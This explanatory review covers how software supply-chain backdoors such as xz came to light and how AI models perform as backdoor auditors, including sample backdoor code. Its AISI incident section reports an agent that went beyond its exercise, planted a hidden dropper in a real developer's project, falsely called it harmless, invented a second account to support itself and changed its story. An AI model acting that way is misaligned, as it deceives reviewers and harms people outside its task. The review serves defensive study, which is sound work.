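The delay occurred without a trigger, so a script could have caught it by timing `sshd -h` as Freund did, but after every library update. The script would have had to run in an environment where the backdoor didn't switch itself off. This idea also relies on hindsight, since before the attack nobody had a particular reason to time a command that prints help text.

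### Scoring projects and people

Other researchers tried to identify vulnerable projects without needing to find malicious code. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores a project on how many important packages depend on it, how easily someone could hide a payload in it, how well its community reviews changes, and how safely it automates its builds. A language model does some of the scoring, such as judging whether the description of a change matches its content.

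They started from 319 important Debian packages and scored the 66 that had a valid public GitHub repository. About 35% of the 66 were rated high risk for binary test files, and 53% for how easily a newcomer could gain the power to approve or merge changes. The xz project scored the maximum of 1 for binary test files and for its importance to other packages. It scored 0.64 for ease of promotion and 0.58 for weak review.

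These scores don't show that the system would have predicted the attack. Yan and colleagues designed the community measures with xz in mind, then used xz as their case study and tested no other known attack. By their published weights, xz's overall community score comes to about 0.53, and more than 80% of the packages fell into the medium band for community risk. They also say that xz's use of unverified GitHub build steps helped the attacker, but the backdoor activated when distributions built their packages, not on GitHub. Changing the language model barely altered the ranking of the packages, but this consistency doesn't show that the scores are right.

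A high score could still help a distribution decide which projects need a second reviewer or a paid maintainer, but it is weak evidence that anyone has attacked them. A third of the packages keep binary files among their tests, so an alert for that feature alone would mostly flag harmless projects.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) looked for warning signs in Jia Tan's behaviour. Jia Tan changed an average of about 132 lines per modified file, compared with 47 for Collin. Some of Jia Tan's commits came at unusual hours, and an analysis of writing style suggested that two people might have used the account.

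Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Przymus and Durieux had found that most of the lines Jia Tan changed were documentation and translations, which could easily produce large changes. Welsh and colleagues note that harmless commits had also arrived at odd hours. The style analysis groups messages by features such as sentence length and mood, but one person can write differently when answering a complaint and when announcing a release. Welsh and colleagues present the work as a research proposal and don't report how many honest contributors would look equally suspicious. A project would need that number before using such a system, since Jia Tan's unusual behaviour is easy to find once the name is known.

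### How other attacks came to light

Attacks on other open-source projects have come to light through side effects, automated monitoring and people checking the code.

In 2018, a volunteer who had taken over event-stream, a JavaScript library, added a dependency that hid code for stealing bitcoin. The code used a decryption function that a new version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, had just marked as outdated. As a result, programmers began to see a warning in nodemon, a common development tool. Ayrton Sparling traced the warning to the new dependency and reported it in November, more than two months after the volunteer added it.

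An attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for using different language models, came to light more quickly in March 2026. The attacker had published a version with code that ran whenever Python started. That code started Python again, which ran the code again, and so on. Callum McMahon investigated after this made a computer run out of memory.

Automatic tools caught two attacks in 2025. StepSecurity, which monitors the machines that projects use to build their software, saw an unexpected network connection from `tj-actions/changed-files`, a ready-made build step that thousands of projects used. Six months later, an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug, two very widely used JavaScript packages, into giving up a password. A scanner run by the security company Aikido flagged the malicious versions. One developer found the same code separately when a build failed because the code called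 a function that an older version of Node.js lacked.

The 2021 PHP attack is the clearest case of malicious code being found by reading it. The attacker pushed two commits under the names of well-known developers and described them as typo fixes. Nikita Popov, one of those developers, said the first was found in a routine review within a couple of hours. The code was hardly disguised, since it ran any command that followed the word "zerodium" in a misspelt browser field. In December 2024, a user of Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images, reported that the published version differed from the repository. The extra code installed a cryptocurrency miner.

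| Attack | First reported sign | Finder | Main knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side effects** | | | |
| event-stream, 2018 | Warning about an outdated function | Nodemon users, then Ayrton Sparling | Normal behaviour |
| xz, 2024 | Too much processor time | Andres Freund | Normal behaviour |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Computer out of memory | Callum McMahon | Normal behaviour |
| **Automated scanners** | | | |
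| tj-actions, 2025 | Unexpected network connection | StepSecurity | Normal behaviour |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Suspicious code in a new version | Aikido | Known disguises |
| **People checking code** | | | |
| PHP, 2021 | Commit that did not match its description | PHP developers | The language |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Package differed from the repository | A user | Origin of the files |

None of the finders needed to know how to exploit a subtle flaw to take control of a machine, because in every case the attacker had supplied working malicious code. These attacks also weren't underhanded in the strict sense, because nobody could seriously call the code a beginner's mistake once it was found.

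### Attacks that nobody has found

The table lists well-known attacks that somebody found, not a sample of all attacks, so it doesn't show that most attacks are discovered through crashes, warnings and delays. A backdoor that causes no errors, contacts no unusual address and looks like an ordinary bug would not be in the table, however common such backdoors were.

Several of the side effects were also avoidable. The LiteLLM attacker could have checked whether the code was already running, and the event-stream attacker could have chosen a different decryption function. If Node.js had not changed its warnings that autumn, the theft might have continued for much longer. Future attackers can read the published explanations and avoid the same mistakes, so later attacks may not be found in the same ways.

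Lins and colleagues concluded that security experts have to assume that similarly sophisticated attacks are in progress, including in closed-source products. Kekäläinen feared that Debian might already contain several similar backdoors. Binarly argued that nobody would develop something so elaborate for a single operation. These worries are reasonable, but none of the three presented evidence of another such backdoor, and Binarly sells tools for finding them. The lack of further discoveries is only weak evidence that no others exist, because few people have examined other packages as closely as Freund examined xz.

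The same problem affects the collections researchers use to test their tools. Kokkonis and colleagues followed up 15 reports of real backdoors and could not get samples for four. A supposed backdoor in a Trendnet device, listed by earlier researchers, turned out to be a harmless built-in password. Finding every backdoor in such a collection shows only that a tool can detect the kind people had already found by other means.

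Planted backdoors partly get around this, because the researchers know how many there are and can count the misses. The nine that an outside researcher planted for the ROSA test are useful for this reason, although that researcher did not have two years to prepare or a reason to defeat that particular tool. Kekäläinen asked for more audits of Debian packages and hoped that people would publish them. Audits that find nothing would be worth publishing too, because without them nobody can tell how many packages people examined for each backdoor they found.

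## 2025 and 2026: AI models as auditors of disguised code

In February 2026 the software company Quesma released BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI models can find backdoors in compiled programs. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so they know what each model missed (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, 2026). They worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains.

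### Backdoors without source code

The team started with four open-source programs: the web server lighttpd, the SSH server Dropbear, Sozu, which spreads web traffic over several servers, and dnsmasq, which gives the devices on a network their addresses. They added backdoors to some copies by hand, compiled them, and gave the models only the compiled files.

The models worked as agents that could run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. Their tools included Ghidra and Radare2, which turn machine instructions back into something like C. In a typical task, a model had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it, so correctly guessing "yes" was not enough.

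BinaryAudit has 33 tasks, but some only test whether a model can operate the tools, and others contain no backdoor, so a model's overall pass rate can be quite different from its score for finding backdoors. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a pass rate of 58% over all 33 tasks, but its backdoor score was only 37%. At the launch in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best backdoor score, 49%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 44%.

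In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in lighttpd in less than five minutes. The backdoor checks web requests for an undocumented header (a labelled line of information sent with the request), runs the header's contents as a command and sends back the output. The model first searched the files for readable words such as "shell" and "exec", and found nothing suspicious. It then listed the outside functions that each library uses and saw that one library used `popen`, which runs commands. This could have been legitimate, so the model looked up which function called `popen`, translated that function into C-like code and read it. Finally, it checked that the main program used the function.

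The function's name, `li_check_debug_header`, had remained in the compiled code. The model wrote that a "debug header" function calling `popen` was "a classic backdoor pattern", so the name probably helped it recognize the backdoor.

Grabowski and colleagues say the backdoors were not particularly sophisticated and that a skilled reverse engineer could spot them fairly easily. On the forum Hacker News, the user 7777332215 predicted that the success rate would drop to zero if an attacker disguised the readable text and the list of outside functions, which any competent attacker would do. stared, one of BinaryAudit's authors, replied that the tasks were entry level but that it was still impressive for a model to solve any of them from machine code alone. Nobody has tested 7777332215's prediction on these tasks, but the xz attacker had taken both precautions, so the searches that worked on lighttpd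 would have turned up much less in liblzma.

### A backdoor found and then dismissed

The backdoor in dnsmasq is seven lines long. A device asks for an address by sending a message with numbered options, and the team made up an option with the number 224. In simplified form, the backdoor does this:

```c
if ((opt = option_find(message, size, 224, 1))) {
    copy_option(command, opt);
    execl("/bin/sh", "sh", "-c", command, NULL);
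}
```

If a message contains option 224, dnsmasq runs the option's contents as a command. (`execl` replaces the program that calls it, so the first command would also have stopped dnsmasq from handing out addresses, and people on the network would soon have noticed.)

Compiling removes the helpful names. In one version of this backdoor, the search for the option looks like this in Ghidra:

```c
lVar18 = FUN_00130550(pcVar41, param_4, 0xe0, 1);
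```

The only trace of option 224 is `0xe0`, which is the same number in base 16.

In the run that Grabowski and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 came very close to identifying the malicious code. It found the text `/bin/sh`, the name of the program that runs commands, traced it to the right function and saw the `execl` call. But dnsmasq can legitimately run commands, because an administrator can set it to run a script whenever it hands out an address. The model concluded that the call was probably part of this feature and moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from. The command came from a message that a device on the network could send, rather than from the administrator's settings.

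Fedora's developers had made a similar mistake in March 2024, when they accepted that a known problem with ifunc explained the errors in xz. Both explanations were reasonable, but one more check could have refuted each of them.

Another version of the dnsmasq task encourages the innocent explanation by printing "Starting DHCP lease script". Quesma's page for this version lists results for 23 models as of March 2026. Four, including Claude Opus 4.6, found the backdoor every time, and eight never did. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a third of the time, although it always passed the basic dnsmasq task. Each model seems to have had only three attempts, so these differences could be partly luck. The failed run of Opus 4.6 suggests that a model can dismiss a backdoor it is able to recognise.

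### False alarms and later scores

In February 2026, models falsely reported a backdoor or another problem in 28% of their attempts on clean programs. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that one server ran the value of a setting called `max-cache-ttl` as a command. The source code checks that this value is a number and never runs it. Someone with only the compiled program would have found the report much harder to disprove.

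Suppose a distribution checks 100,000 programs, ten of which contain a backdoor. An auditor that finds 49% of backdoors, with a false positive rate of 28%, would flag about five of the ten and about 28,000 clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use requires a false positive rate below 0.001%, which here would mean at most about one false report.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives updated scores. As of 23 November 2026, it covered 26 models, none newer than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so its scores are little guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The top score was still 49%, which Opus 4.6 now shared with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini model had a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2-Codex, set to reason for as long as possible, found 46% of the backdoors with no false positives, which is much more useful than finding 49% with frequent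 false alarms. But if it made three attempts at each task, as Opus 4.5 did, it made fewer than 100 attempts at clean programs, too few to establish a false positive rate anywhere near 0.001%.

At its ordinary setting, the same GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% of the backdoors. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 2% to 18% when it reasoned for longest. The extra reasoning taught neither model anything new about attacks in general, so a model with a low score may have the knowledge to find a backdoor but not have looked for long enough. Grabowski and colleagues saw models translate functions at random, or spend all their effort on a harmless library while the backdoor was elsewhere.

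The tools also limit what BinaryAudit can measure. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load Caddy, a web server written in Go, and then gave incorrect results. The team therefore left out Go programs, although IDA Pro, a commercial tool, loaded the same file in five minutes and produced usable code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which introduced another reverse-engineering test in August, also found that AI agents that are good at security work on source code still struggle with compiled programs.

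### Comparing two versions of xz

A reviewer with an earlier, clean copy of a program can focus on what changed. *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and reports a test of it on the backdoored xz library.

The system compares two compiled versions of a program and discards every function that is the same in both. An AI model then describes each remaining function in ordinary language and rates how sensitive it is. Finally, a model reads the descriptions of the highest-scoring functions (five in the xz test) and outputs MALICIOUS or BENIGN.

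The model rates each function as none, low, medium or high on five scales. Two of them cover what the function does (*B*) and which resources it uses (*R*). The others cover the possible damage to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). Each rating stands for a number from 0 to 0.6, and the system combines the numbers like this:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *R*)

*M* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

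score = 5.3*S* + 6.1*M*, or 0 if *M* is 0.

For example, a function that sends passwords over the network might get ratings of high for *B* and *R* (0.6 each), high for *C* (0.56) and none for the rest. Then *S* is 0.84, *M* is 0.56 and the score is 7.9. A function that the model rates as unable to do damage scores 0, however strange it is, and will probably never reach the final step. The system therefore depends on the model recognizing what a disguised function can do when it first reads it.

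For the xz test, Udeshi and colleagues compared the backdoored liblzma 5.6.0 with the clean version 5.4.7, which left 79 functions. Both OpenAI's GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5 mini placed functions from the backdoor among their top five. These were the verdicts:

| Descriptions written by | Verdict of GPT-5 | Verdict of GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

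GPT-5 mini failed only when it worked from its own descriptions. It reached the right verdict from GPT-5's descriptions, and GPT-5 did so from either set.

GPT-5 described one function's behaviour as "atypical for liblzma" and noted that it did something extra only if a counter was 1. This fits the backdoor, which did nothing on the first call to `_get_cpuid` except count it, and acted on the second. The published descriptions mention possible crashes and attempts to frustrate analysis, but not logins. Much like Freund in his first private report, GPT-5 flagged the code as out of place but did not identify its purpose.

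GPT-5 may also have recognised the attack. It came out in August 2025, more than a year after Freund's announcement, and its descriptions show that it had identified the library as liblzma. Udeshi and colleagues don't mention checking for this. The detail about the counter probably came from the code itself, but articles about xz could still have influenced the verdict. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the library's name or planting the same technique in a different library.

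Their main test is less open to this objection. They added three kinds of malware to six open-source programs. One locked users' files for ransom, another gave an attacker remote control, and the third used the computer to flood other servers with traffic. With GPT-5 mini, the system caught 64% of the infected updates at its best setting, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

That precision depends heavily on the share of updates in the test that were malicious. The researchers prepared one clean update and three infected ones for each of 98 pairs of versions. By their figures, about four of the 98 clean updates caused a false alarm, or roughly 4%. If only one update in 1,000 were malicious, the same system would produce about 40 alarms per 1,000 updates, about 98% of them false.

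### Reading source code

AI models have more information when they can read the source code, but they often report flaws in code that has just been repaired. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files from real open-source projects for *When AI Agrees Too Much*. The files covered three familiar types of flaw: injection into database queries, injection into web pages, and reading or writing outside the permitted memory. Half of the files were longer than 707 lines, and half of the repairs changed no more than five lines.

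The researchers asked six models whether each file was vulnerable. When the instructions contained no hint about the answer, the models flagged these shares of the files:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Repaired files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% |
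| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% |

The second column shows that five of the models flagged almost everything, so their results in the first column do not show that they are excellent auditors. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not distinguish between the two groups at all. Some alarms about repaired files may have been right, since a long file can contain a second, unreported flaw. The researchers checked a sample for such flaws.

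They also read the explanation for every vulnerable file that a model had flagged. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate model, had pointed to an unrelated problem in 46% of these files, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 71%. Opus 4.5 therefore identified the real flaw in at most about half of the vulnerable files, though a yes-or-no test would have given it credit for nearly all of them. BinaryAudit avoids much of this problem by asking for the location.

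As far as anyone knows, none of these flaws was deliberate, but underhanded code often imitates such flaws, so the results are more relevant to deniable backdoors than results from a test with an undisguised command. Four of the six models were already old when the study appeared, and stronger ones have come out since.

Several studies from 2026 examined how comments, change descriptions and other information accompanying code affect AI reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that misleading descriptions could get harmful changes past two AI review tools in real use, and that hiding the descriptions from the tools restored detection in every affected case. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the related work. Shahriar and colleagues found that information about a function's author or earlier checks influenced all eight models tested, mainly by changing how readily they raised an alarm.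 By contrast, in a test with 100 samples, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on the most advanced models. *ALIBI* found that removing unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust comments.

Thornton's result may mean that newer models resist this better, or that 100 samples were too few to detect a small effect. Removing the text is an easy precaution either way, but it deprives a reviewer of some useful evidence. PHP's developers caught the commit planted in 2021 partly because the code did not match its description as a typo fix. An AI reviewer could first judge the code without the description, then check whether the two agree.

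Published entries from the underhanded code contests would be an obvious next test for these models, but the results would be hard to interpret. The organisers have explained the winning tricks online, and a model's training data could include those explanations. Newly written programs would be a fairer test, especially if some were harmless.

### A malicious change written by an AI agent

In July 2026 an AI agent wrote malicious code for a real open-source project and argued with a person who objected to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed the case on 4 August. AISI had asked agents to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents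 took unauthorised actions on the internet. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was trying to reach a piece of protected data inside the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model detected one of the machines contacting GitHub and searched there for a project the machine might be downloading software from. It chose the work of a developer who had no connection with the exercise.

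The agent sent the developer a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) containing a genuine bug fix and a hidden dropper, code that installs other malware. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the dropper also checked its environment to avoid running during the project's automatic tests. The xz attacker's build script had similarly avoided running in unsuitable environments.

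Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the dropper. He told Reuters (2026) that he was looking for projects to contribute to because more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. He posted a warning on the page of the project, a network scanner called myNetwork. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then used a second account, in the name of an invented German engineer, to support its claim.

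These replies made Demir wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. Both steps supported his first impression, and the project's developer rejected the change for security reasons. The opening summary of AISI's report says a maintainer caught the code, but the messages Reuters checked indicate that Demir, a bystander, raised the alarm.

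According to SC Media, the agent also altered the code after Demir's warning and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. That explanation is hard to believe because the dropper was inside an otherwise ordinary bug fix, and the agent's change of story made it even less believable.

The invented engineer resembles the unknown people who pressured xz's maintainer. But the agent's whole attempt lasted 34 hours, compared with more than two years for Jia Tan's.

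AISI discovered what was happening on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It said it found no evidence of real-world harm, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

People disagree about how to describe the agent's behaviour. In October, Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment", and Constantin reports that the model continued even after it was told its targets were real. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasised the role of the people who had set up the test. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Demir did not need to settle this question, or even know he was dealing with an AI, because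 a dropper does not belong in a network scanner, whatever its author intended.

Claude's contribution to the defence is unclear. Demir already suspected this code when he asked for help, so the case doesn't show that Claude would have found the dropper by itself. In another real attack in 2026, an AI reviewer noticed the problem first. Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos* reports that an automated attacker targeted several software projects and that Claude Code, used by a project called Ambient Code, detected the attacker's malicious instructions in 82 seconds. However, those instructions were ordinary sentences addressed to an AI assistant, not disguised code.

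### Which knowledge the models used

The models' explanations give some idea of which of the six kinds of knowledge the models relied on, but this evidence is imperfect because a model can reach a correct verdict and give a bad reason for it, as Alexopoulos and colleagues often found.

It is easiest to recognise when a model is using its knowledge of common disguises. Claude Opus 4.5 searched lighttpd for words and functions that often appear in backdoors, and described what it found as a classic pattern. Looking for familiar patterns works well for common tricks, but much less well against an attacker who avoids them.

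The models also used background knowledge of normal behaviour. The xz backdoor didn't fit GPT-5's idea of what a compression library should do. Similar knowledge, that dnsmasq sometimes runs scripts, misled Claude Opus 4.6. Freund had a more precise baseline because he could time logins on his own server. BinaryAudit's agents mostly examined files without comparable measurements from a clean copy.

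In the xz test, people who knew where the files came from chose a clean version for the comparison, so the models never had to decide which version to trust. In some BinaryAudit tasks, the agent gets three copies of a program and must identify which ones contain a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues expected these tasks to be easier than finding the exact function, but they were not. Having several copies evidently doesn't help much unless the agent compares them well.

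The published examples required little exploit knowledge. The backdoors in lighttpd and dnsmasq already contain the step that runs the attacker's command, so a model has to recognise that step and find out who controls the command. In the vulnerable files in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, the attacker's input has to create the harmful step. A model that doesn't know how attackers exploit such flaws might do badly on these files. However, the researchers attributed the false alarms to overlooked safety checks, failure to follow data through the program, neglected protections and plain misreading. Careful reading might prevent these errors, while knowing more attacks would not necessarily help.

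None of these tests changed what a model had learned, so they can't show how much an auditor depends on offensive security material. To measure that, researchers would have to train two otherwise similar models, one without that material, and test both on the same set of disguised malicious programs and harmless ones. They would also have to decide what to leave out. A detailed account of the xz backdoor can help defenders recognise the technique and attackers copy it, so a model trained without such accounts might lose knowledge of disguises as well as exploits.

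AISI's exercise did not test the value of offensive knowledge to an auditor either. The filters it switched off restrict what people can use a model for but don't remove anything the model has learned, so comparing a model with and without them would measure only the effect of the filters.
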